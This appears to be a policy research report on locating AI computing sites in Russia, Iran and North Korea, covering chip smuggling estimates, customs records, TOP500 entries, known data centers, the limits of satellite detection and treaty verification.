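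The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), covers weapons, troops and oil. It relies heavily on information from governments and often attributes a claim only to "an MSMT participating state". One state estimated that North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million rounds of ammunition in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public information, put the figure at 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The estimates cover different periods and types of ammunition, and readers can check the reasoning only for the Open Source Centre's.

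The second report covers cyber operations and IT workers abroad. It is more useful for finding computers because, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, it names front companies with their locations and describes IT facilities inside North Korea. 38 North criticises the report for listing many ways of moving money without showing how they connect, which an investigator would need to know to trace who paid for a shipment of GPUs.

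Neither report is about imports of computing hardware. The MSMT has said that later reports will cover other violations.

### Measuring the blind spot in China

No outsider knows how many shipments to the three countries have left no public record. Researchers have studied the problem most closely for China, which is also subject to American export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists allegations from court cases and news reports covering chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000.

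Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. It discounts the alleged cases, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then scales up to account for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds chips that bypass these sellers. Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e. The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they draw on some of the same news reports.

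Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, across which the estimated total changes by a factor of eight. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so the assumption draws on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list. In the larger case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. The defendants allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The customs and sales records would have shown an ordinary customer in Southeast Asia.

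The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI uses the difference of 50,000 as the alleged number of missing chips, without evidence that all of them went to China. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reported that the company's former head had helped move 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of those may have moved in 2026, after the period Epoch AI covered. Even so, if the report is right, this case alone involved more chips than the roughly 157,000 on Epoch AI's entire list.

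Forecasts have missed by even more. In 2023 Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips to China in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Grunewald and Fist later estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 that year.

It would be a mistake to apply China's ratio of known to total chip smuggling to Russia, Iran or North Korea. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters. American courts also have power over companies such as Supermicro. North Korea has no open chip market and no independent press. Russia does have sellers who advertise. Ukrainian soldiers have also recovered Western chips from Russian weapons, which helped investigators trace suppliers, but servers in data centers do not leave wreckage to examine.

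Small shipments are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's list includes the case of a student who carried six chips, equivalent to 1.9 H100s, into China, which is public only because a journalist found it. A hundred such deliveries would barely change an estimate for China, but they could matter a great deal in North Korea.

Rented computing power doesn't appear in import records. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

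### How soon the records appear

The Indian shipments became public two to six months after they took place, which is unusually fast. Prosecutors described Supermicro deliveries from April and May 2025 in a March 2026 indictment. Yle's analysis covers some imports that were more than four years old. An operator could install the servers, train a model and move the model elsewhere before anyone reported the purchase.

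Records identify owners and quantities better than locations. The Indian data listed two importers and at least 998 servers, but an importer's registered address is often just an office. A tender may list the delivery site, if the buyer still publishes tenders.

Even without an address, analysts can use the quantity of equipment to work out what to look for. If one company received all 998 servers, it would need nearly 10 megawatts of electricity to run them, plus more for cooling. Analysts could then check satellite images of the buildings that the company owns or rents for new chillers or a larger substation. If they found nothing, the company might have resold the servers, split them between several sites or left them in a warehouse.

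## Computing sites known in Russia, Iran and North Korea

Outsiders can name most of the large computing sites in these countries only because the owners announced them. The main exceptions are two Iranian data centers that appeared in reports of airstrikes.

| Site | Location | Owner | Size | Date | How outsiders know of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov | Russia, city not listed | Yandex | About 1,180 H100e together | 2021 | Owner's entries in a public ranking |
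| Christofari Neo | Russia, city not listed | Sber | About 250 H100e | 2021 | Owner's entry in the same ranking |
| MSU-270 | Moscow | Moscow State University | Perhaps 100 H100e | 2023 | University announcement |
| Kalininsky data center | Udomlya, Tver region | Rosatom | No reliable AI figure | In operation | Owner's publicity |
| New Yandex data center | Vladimir | Yandex | More than 40 MW | Due in 2026 | Company blog, trade press |
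| New Cloud.ru data center | Domodedovo, near Moscow | Cloud.ru | Possibly more than 56 MW | Under construction since June 2026 | Company statement, industry directory |
| Simorgh | Tehran | Amirkabir University of Technology | 0.56 petaflops | 2021 | Official announcement |
| Bank Sepah data center | Tehran | Bank Sepah | Unknown | March 2026 | Press reports of a strike |
| Sharif University data center | Tehran | Sharif University of Technology | Unknown | April 2026 | State media, after a strike |
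| Internet Communication Bureau | Pyongyang | State agency | Unknown | 2015 to 2018 | State media, satellite images, a photograph |

### Russian supercomputers in the TOP500

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. Owners take part voluntarily. They run a standard benchmark, which solves a very large set of linear equations, and submit the result in petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second).

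In November 2021 the TOP500 list included seven Russian supercomputers, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had three, and Sber, its largest bank, had two. Moscow State University and the mobile operator MTS had one each. The June 2026 ranks below are from TOP500 (2026).

| Machine | Owner | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 | Nvidia A100 chips | H100e |
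| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 19 | 101 | 1,592 | 500 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 36 | 134 | 1,088 | 340 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 40 | 161 | 1,056 | 330 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 43 | 167 | 792 | 250 |
| Christofari | Sber | 72 | Below 200, if listed | | |
| Lomonosov-2 | Moscow State University | 241 | Below 200, if listed | | |
| Grom | MTS | 294 | Below 200, if listed | | |

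The chip count for Chervonenkis is from Yandex's own page, *Supercomputers*. The other three counts can be worked out from the number of cores listed in the TOP500, which counts each of the 108 processing units in an A100 as a core. A server with eight A100s and two 64-core processors therefore has 992 cores. Galushkin has 134,912 cores, exactly the number in 136 such servers, which would hold 1,088 A100s.

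The same calculation gives 195 servers for Chervonenkis, but Yandex says the machine has 199. Yandex probably ran the benchmark on slightly less than the whole machine. The chip counts for the other machines could be a little low for the same reason.

These entries are old. Chervonenkis is still listed at the 21.53 petaflops that Yandex published in 2021. It had dropped to 79th by June 2025, when it was still the highest-ranked Russian machine, according to The Moscow Times (2025), and it fell another 22 places in the following year. It fell because other countries added faster machines, so its rank doesn't show whether Yandex has since expanded, moved or dismantled it. In *An Approach to Analyzing the Entries of HPC Systems in Supercomputer Ratings*, Kuleshov and Nikitenko (2026) describe a tool for tracking how long Russian systems stay in such rankings. They say there was no convenient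 way to do this before.

The November 2026 edition of the TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), so the Russian machines have probably dropped few places since June.

The June list gives no power figures for any of the four machines. Yandex's page gives 583 kilowatts for Chervonenkis. ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis* gives the same figure, probably copied from Yandex's specifications. That is 366 watts per A100, which is less than the chip's 400-watt rating and leaves no power for the rest of the server. The figure may be an average from a test, or it may exclude some of the equipment. With Epoch AI's overheads, the machine would need about 1.1 megawatts of IT power.

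An owner can also leave a machine off the TOP500 list. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, first appeared on it in June 2026, in first place, so nobody could have learned from earlier lists that China was building the world's fastest computer.

### Newer clusters and data centers in Russia

Moscow State University announced its MSU-270 supercomputer in 2023. The university said it had about 100 of the "latest graphics accelerators" but did not name the maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online*. The advertised speed of 400 petaflops works out to about 4 per chip, close to the 3.96 Nvidia advertises for the H100 in 8-bit calculations with sparsity. The chips could well be H100s or the version Nvidia made for China, though both of the university's numbers are round and another chip might fit.

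A second university machine, at HSE University, is due by the end of 2026. HSE says it will be used mainly for AI and will run alongside the university's existing supercomputer, cHARISMa.

The commercial projects are much larger. In September 2025 Yandex announced a data center for its cloud service. *Yandex to Launch Availability Zone at Data Center in Vladimir, Russia* (Oladimeji, 2025) places it in Vladimir, about 180 kilometres east of Moscow. It is planned to have more than 40 megawatts and a PUE of 1.1. According to the company's own announcement, *Infrastructure updates* (Puzyrevskiy), outdoor air will cool the racks in both summer and winter.

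This design makes the site harder to assess from above, because it may have few or no chillers to count. An analyst would have to rely on the substation or on Yandex's own figure. If the 40 megawatts are total facility power, a PUE of 1.1 leaves about 36 megawatts for computing, enough for about 30,000 H100s. But this is a general cloud site, and Yandex reports growing demand for ordinary virtual processors, so AI chips may use only a small part of the power.

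Cloud.ru, a cloud company formerly part of Sber, rents 56.1 megawatts of data center capacity. In April 2026 its acting chief executive announced a site of its own in the Moscow region, which might have more capacity than the company rents. www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds* (2026) puts the cost at about 30 billion rubles and says the company is testing Russian and Chinese servers for the site. Data Center Map, an industry directory, places the site in Domodedovo, south of Moscow, and says construction began in June. Satellite images from this period would be worth buying because the foundations may still be visible.

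The rented 56.1 megawatts are in buildings that belong to other companies, so any inventory that adds tenants' figures to landlords' will count the same power twice.

Rosatom, the state nuclear company, has its best-known data center in Udomlya, beside the Kalinin nuclear power plant. The head of Rosatom's subsidiary Atomdata-Center said that 30 to 40 data center hubs, each serving several regions, were under discussion, according to CNews' *В России будут строить гигантские межрегиональные ЦОД* (2026).

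Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecommunications company, is one of the largest commercial operators. It was in talks with the mining company Norilsk Nickel about underground data centers, according to Baxtel's *Russia / Россия Data Center Market*.

A Russian government plan from September 2025 provides for eight data centers with more than 10,000 racks by 2036 (Xinhua's *Russia plans to build eight new data centers by 2036* (2025)). In November 2026 President Vladimir Putin proposed public-private partnerships to build data centers faster and connect them directly to existing power stations (CNews' *Путин предложил создавать государственно-частные партнерства для ускоренного строительства ЦОД* (2026)). If that happens, it would make sense to check the country's power stations for new data centers.

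Few of these plans should go on a map yet. TechCentral.ie reports that Russia had 128 data center projects in planning but only 42 under active construction, and that construction volume fell by more than 41% between May 2023 and May 2026. The 42 projects are worth 282 billion rubles, or 6.7 billion each on average. Cloud.ru's planned site would cost more than four times that average, so it is unusually large for Russia.

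A Russian decree of November 2, 2026 makes it harder to tell who uses a data center from who owns it. According to Baxtel, the decree requires private data center operators to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for the government. Following drone strikes, it also lets Russian companies use data centers abroad if the FSB, the security service, approves. A state agency could therefore be running an AI system in a private data center in Moscow, and a Russian company could be running one in another country.

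### Russia's total capacity

Data centers and cryptocurrency mines in Russia together draw 4 gigawatts, according to www1.ru's *Mining, AI, and Data Centers Begin to Compete for Electricity in Russia* (2026). The Ministry of Digital Development expects data centers to need at least 2 gigawatts more by 2030.

Rack counts suggest that commercial data centers account for a small part of the 4 gigawatts. *Russian data center market*, by IXcellerate, one of the largest operators, says that 4,600 new rack spaces in 2025 would add 5% to the previous year's capacity. That implies about 97,000 racks by the end of 2025. At 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack, they would draw between 0.5 and 1 gigawatt. Most of the rest is presumably mining and data centers that companies run for their own use.

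None of these sources separates AI chips from other computing hardware. The rack count doesn't show the difference either, because a rack can hold a few old web servers or modern equipment that, by Cloud.ru's estimate, can draw 150 kilowatts.

The location data are also rough. bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* reports that Russia has 194 commercial data centers, that about 85% of them were in Moscow until recently, and that Siberia and the Far East now have more than 15%. Both percentages can be right only if Moscow's share has fallen, because St. Petersburg and Kazan also have data centers.

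It also describes fast growth in Siberia, with Chinese companies as customers. www1.ru (2026), however, reports low demand for data centers in regional cities such as Yekaterinburg and Kazan, where they are appearing because Moscow is short of electricity. An executive at the hosting company Selectel says local companies mostly open small sites, while the large operators' customers are in Moscow.

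Moscow's data centers are about 95% full, and new power lines are not due until 2030 to 2032, so a large new AI cluster there would probably need its own generators or have to displace existing customers. Directories can help analysts narrow the search. For example, Baxtel's *Moscow / Москва́ Data Center Market* lists a 10-megawatt building of 64,583 square feet (6,000 square metres), and an analyst can compare both figures with a satellite image.

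### Iran: announcements and airstrikes

Iran's best-known supercomputer is Simorgh, at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran. Officials unveiled it in May 2021, saying it ran at 0.56 petaflops and would soon reach 1. At 0.56 petaflops it was too slow for the TOP500 at the time, and Chervonenkis is 38 times as fast. Neither speed is a good measure of AI performance, because the benchmark behind such figures uses more precise arithmetic than AI models need.

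Iran's government presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Reports of a wartime strike the following year give better evidence of where it runs. According to state media, an Israeli-US strike early on April 6, 2026 damaged a data center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, along with laboratories and a mosque. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) says the data center supports the AI platform and other digital services.

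The campus's location was already public, but the strike linked the platform to a particular site, and most announcements don't identify one. "Supports" could mean that the site hosts the whole platform or only part of it. The report also doesn't prove that the attackers were aiming at the computers. Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure at Iranian academic institutions, while Iranian state media had an interest in publicising damage to a university.

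Scans would have been little use for confirming the damage, because Sharif University had no visible machines on most of the days that Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka studied in late March and early April. Satellite images from before and after the strike would be more useful, and might show which building was hit and what cooling equipment it had.

An earlier strike reportedly hit the data center of Bank Sepah, a large state bank in Tehran. w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) says the bank is reportedly used to pay the salaries of Iranian soldiers and the Revolutionary Guards. That would be a reason to attack it unrelated to AI.

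Other accounts may refer to the same strike. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says US or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data center in Tehran in March. Egypt Independent says the United States attacked one of Iran's data centers after Iran had bombarded several in neighbouring countries. An analyst who treats each report as a separate strike could count one damaged building three times.

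Iran's cloud and state data centers are known mainly by operator. The cloud provider Arvan has offered customers a choice of data centers in Tehran and Tabriz. The 2026 shutdowns drew attention to HostIran, and US sanctions drew attention to the central bank's Informatics Services Corporation. Investigators can start from these names, but neither the names nor the reports of the two strikes provide power figures or chip counts. Adding the named sites together would therefore not produce a meaningful estimate of Iran's AI computing capacity.

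### The Internet Communication Bureau in Pyongyang

The clearest North Korean candidate is a five-storey building on the bank of the Taedong River, a couple of blocks south of Kim Il Sung Square. State media announced its construction and called it the Internet Communication Bureau. The groundbreaking ceremony was held on November 25, 2015.

38 North's *North Korea and the Internet* tracked the construction in satellite images, which show the empty site in May 2015, then the excavation, and foundation walls and pillars by September 2016. On July 12, 2018, the outside looked nearly finished. A visitor's photograph from September 2017 shows the covered entrance and the shape of the roof, which would be hard to make out from directly above. Work on a second building next door began between April and October 2017, and its purpose was also unknown.

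Unlike the unnamed building at Yongbyon, whose purpose analysts had to work out, this one had a name from the beginning, but the name did not establish what would be inside. 38 North suggested that the building might hold the servers for North Korea's few public websites, or serve as a gateway where the state monitors and controls international traffic.

The guest list supports a connection with the public internet. The minister of posts and telecommunications spoke at the ceremony, and the chairman of Thai Loxpac, the foreign partner in Star Joint Venture, also attended. 38 North thought a hacking center was unlikely because the government would probably not have publicised one or involved a foreign company. This argument is fair for the plans in 2015, but it can't rule out a later change of use.

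The building's size is weak evidence of a large data center. A few dozen websites need only a few racks, so most of the five floors could be offices. 38 North does not mention chillers, a row of generators or a substation. An analyst could look for them in newer images, but even with a clear view of the roof, they might not be able to tell a small server room's cooling from ordinary air conditioning.

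More recent reports have focused on hardware and rented computing. Data Center Dynamics describes a study for 38 North by Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Sanctions limit North Korea's ability to build data centers, but Kim warned that the country could use shell companies to rent cloud computing abroad. He does not accuse any particular provider. If Kim is right, the most powerful computers North Koreans use might be listed among another country's data centers, under the name of a well-known cloud company.

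There is too little evidence to estimate North Korea's AI computing capacity, even roughly. The Pyongyang building has no published power figure, and the reports of smuggled GPUs give no quantities.

### The known sites and the world's largest

The four Russian machines with known chip counts total about 1,430 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,112,000, nearly 800 times as much. Yandex's planned 40 megawatts in Vladimir are about 4% of the IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle site. There are also large sites outside the United States, such as DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, the fifth-largest in Epoch AI's directory, which has 473 megawatts.

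Russia's 4 gigawatts for all data centers and mines are about a fifth of the total facility power of the 96 AI sites in that directory. AI accounts for only part of those 4 gigawatts, and its share is unknown, so the gap in AI power must be wider.

Some of Russia's neighbours have disclosed newer hardware. Two machines in Kazakhstan rank 104th and 122nd in the June 2026 list, and their core counts correspond to 464 and 400 Nvidia H200 chips. Together they have about 60% of the 8-bit computing capacity of the four Russian machines. In Armenia, the company Firebird plans to install more than 70,000 GPUs by the end of 2027. Nvidia's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* describes the site as the largest of its kind in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia. But Nvidia is promoting its own customer and may not know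 what Russian buyers have obtained through intermediaries.

Customs records can reveal computing capacity that owners don't announce. The 998 servers that an Indian drug company sent to Russia in 2024 would hold 7,984 H100s, more than five times the combined capacity of the four listed Russian machines. A Bank of America system with 512 H100s ranked 102nd in June 2026, one place below Chervonenkis. Scaling from that system, a quarter of the servers from India running together would be almost four times as fast as Chervonenkis.

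Yet in June 2025, ten months after the last of those shipments, Chervonenkis was still the top Russian entry. The buyers may have split the servers among many customers or not wanted to advertise them. The servers could also be in commercial data centers that the directories already list under the landlord's name.

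## How small or well hidden a site can be before it is missed

Outsiders looking for an unannounced site rely on the building's appearance, its power draw and records of its purchases. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how well this works for sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e.

### Four sizes of site

The estimates assume roughly one kilowatt per H100. The paper describes the three smaller sizes in detail, and the cooling in the table's top row is extrapolated from the row below.

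| Size | Power | Cooling | Ordinary sites that look similar or draw power in the same way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals and campuses |
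| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hotels, supermarkets, hospitals, mid-size offices, cold stores |
| 100 H100e | About 100 kW | A few indoor units with small condensers outside | A large share of all commercial buildings |

The biggest drop in detectability is between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a one-megawatt site typically uses air-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, but they contain 19% of commercial floor space, so a chiller next to a mid-size building doesn't stand out.

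A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its outdoor condensers look like those of ordinary packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Small data centers are also hard to pick out in electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. An analyst with a utility's records could check a few hundred large users one by one. But a steady load of 100 kilowatts is typical of mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers.

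Other methods do not make up for these limits. Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres wide, but only on the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace. Monitoring network traffic from outside misses most of the traffic in a training run, which passes between chips inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country.

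### How firm the ten-megawatt limit is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts, if nobody is hiding them. The only test behind this number is Clymer's small classifier study. The largest data center the classifier missed was 3.2 megawatts, but the sample contained none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the study doesn't show where in that range the classifier would start to miss sites.

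The argument from cooling equipment independently supports the limit, but it relies mostly on American building statistics and equipment makers' reference designs. Yandex's planned 40-megawatt site in Vladimir is four times the supposed limit, but it will use outdoor air for cooling and so may lack most of this equipment.

Finding a building in the first place is harder still. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, said it often misses American sites below 100 megawatts, which are numerous and could add up to a significant amount of computing. That threshold roughly reflects what a search based on public clues has achieved in a country with open records, rather than a technical limit.

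Draft treaties set their limits far below the size at which satellite detection seems reliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring above 16 H100s, less than one six-hundredth of that size. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls clusters below 8 H100e effectively undetectable because no known method could reliably find them all.

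A cluster that small can still matter for research. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed less than 8 H100e for about half of those innovations. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to advance the state of the art would eventually need a bigger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

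### Ten megawatts hold more each year

A site that stays under a fixed limit in megawatts can hold more computing as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site had 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts of IT power in September 2026, or about 840 H100e per megawatt. It projects 904,000 H100e and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. A site with 10 megawatts of IT power would hold about 8,400 H100e at the first density and 22,900 at the second.

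These averages include the site's older buildings. Epoch AI assigns each building 79 megawatts, so the density of the newest ones can be calculated separately. The A100 row in the table uses the same overheads as the hypothetical site with ten chillers.

| Hardware | H100e per MW | Held by 10 MW | Power needed for 10,000 H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 servers | 450 | 4,500 H100e | 22 MW |
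| Omaha, whole site, September 2026 | 840 | 8,400 H100e | 11.9 MW |
| Omaha, third building alone, 2026 | 1,410 | 14,100 H100e | 7.1 MW |
| Omaha, whole site, 2028 (projected) | 2,290 | 22,900 H100e | 4.4 MW |
| Omaha, fifth building alone, 2028 (projected) | 5,080 | 50,800 H100e | 2.0 MW |

If the projection is right, a cluster of 10,000 H100e built with the newest chips of 2028 would need only 2 megawatts. It would have chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket, and Clymer's classifier missed a larger site. Stating the detection limit as "10,000 H100e" is therefore misleading, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment.

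The last two rows are uncertain. Google had not started construction of the fourth and fifth buildings in mid-May 2026, and Epoch AI expects them mainly because there is cleared land. Google also uses its own chips, which a buyer in Russia or Iran would struggle to get. The closed states will probably lag behind, but their hardware will also improve. The B300 servers that Runli Tech advertised to Russian customers in October 2026 would provide perhaps 13,000 H100e from 10 megawatts, about three times as much as the A100s in Russia's listed supercomputers would provide from the same power.

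Better algorithms add to this problem by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same systems. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the rules against hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to become unenforceable as a result. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites are less affected, because inspectors can do both chip by chip.

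### Sites hidden on purpose

Everything above assumes an operator who is not trying to hide the site. If the operator is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. This range is a judgement that they say is very uncertain, and no public test has measured how often analysts miss a disguised data center.

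A data center installed in an existing industrial building may require no construction that satellites could record, because the building already has a power connection and regular deliveries. Its heat could still help analysts identify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run continuously. Analysts would need several clear thermal images of the same roof at different hours, and a factory that runs day and night might look much the same.

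The excavation for an underground site is often visible, but the finished rooms are not. Governments already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten think seismic sensors are most useful for this, if someone can place them close enough. Analysts can confirm that a tunnel exists and still know little about what is inside, as American officials learned at Kumch'ang-ni.

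Operators can also spread a cluster across several sites. Ten one-megawatt sites have the same total capacity as one ten-megawatt site, but each is far below the limit for satellite detection. Splitting a training run this way slows it, because the chips have to exchange data over slower links. Newer training methods need less of this exchange, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes their progress as a challenge to inspections for undeclared clusters. Whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from owner to owner, don't depend on the size of a building, and the paper predicts that they will keep working with small clusters.

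### Data centers under water

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examined whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100e in the sea. Underwater data centers already exist on a small scale. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule drew only 240 kilowatts and held no GPUs, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

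The study estimates that the cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, which one submarine power cable could deliver. Seawater would carry the heat away. At 2 megawatts per capsule, more than anyone has demonstrated, the operator would need 75 to 100 capsules, spread over about 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

Repairs are the main obstacle to training a large model in sealed capsules. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Many of these faults require a technician to replug or clean an optical connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. An operator could install many spare links and servers, but this would be expensive and cause long delays.

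A finished site of this kind would be hard to detect:

- In a calm lake, 150 megawatts of waste heat could warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C if only the top 10 metres mix in summer. In open coastal water, currents usually dilute the heat until it disappears among natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.
- Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound.
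- Neither ordinary satellite images nor radar can show a capsule 35 metres down.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site needs. Most of these ships carry transponders that report their position. The capsules would have to come from yards that can build large pressure vessels, and satellites can monitor those yards. Repair ships would also keep returning to the site after it was built.

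Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are an unlikely way to evade a treaty, because easier ways exist. Staff can repair machines in an underground site. An ordinary industrial building is simpler still, since it needs little construction and its deliveries and workers attract no attention. Once running, it might be easier to detect than an underwater site, but it requires none of the marine work that would most likely expose such a site.

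Shipyards are less of a bottleneck for Russia, Iran and North Korea, which all build submarines. Electricity is a bigger obstacle for North Korea, where 200 megawatts would be about 7% of average national output. The study covers only very large training runs. A site of one or two megawatts would have little reason to be under water, because it would look like an ordinary business on land.

### How 98.5% and 100,000 hidden chips can both be right

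The most optimistic public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a plan in July 2026 for the United States and China to control AI jointly. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centers that each side can audit. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to the rest.

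This is mostly consistent with the view that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000 chips. Even if the search went as well as the project expects, the chips it missed could fill three sites of 100,000 or thirty of 10,000.

The project's own estimates for a future agreement allow for more hidden capacity. Its supplement on covert projects, quoted in a reader's comment on the project's post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that China, with a year's head start, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e. The post's author replied that the estimate doesn't account for the chance of detecting the project later.

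The two percentages are also shares of different totals. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident about 98.5% of China's chips, while the quoted range is a share of the world's computing capacity. If China owned a tenth of that capacity, a diversion of 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's own. The project's members say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

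Its members can accept a remainder this large because they care mainly about relative speed. They estimate that cutting computing power tenfold would make an AI-driven acceleration of AI research about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would then need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, and the legal projects would stay ahead. This reasoning is less useful for finding one harmful system that already exists, because the absolute number of hidden chips then matters, and 300,000 is a large number.

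Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound holds only if all the traced chips are in known places, but a company can be on record as owning chips that it keeps in a building nobody has identified. At the time, Epoch AI had located data centers holding only 15% of the chips.

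### What remains outside an agreement

The 98.5% estimate depends on records, auditors and inspectors that two cooperating governments would provide. In a closed state that has signed no agreement, some of this help is unavailable and some is weaker.

Hiding a site doesn't remove all supplier records, because Dell and Nvidia keep theirs outside Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that data centers use many specialised components besides chips, whose makers also have records. But these records can be used to trace goods reliably only as far as the first buyer who lies. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China has a wide range, which suggests that sales records are not a reliable guide to where chips end up.

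Open-source mapping can't use inspections, since they require the state's consent. Even consent given in advance may not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse, but according to Scher no member has ever demanded one. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares buildings with their declared designs. This method could expose hidden rooms in a data center, but only if inspectors are allowed inside.

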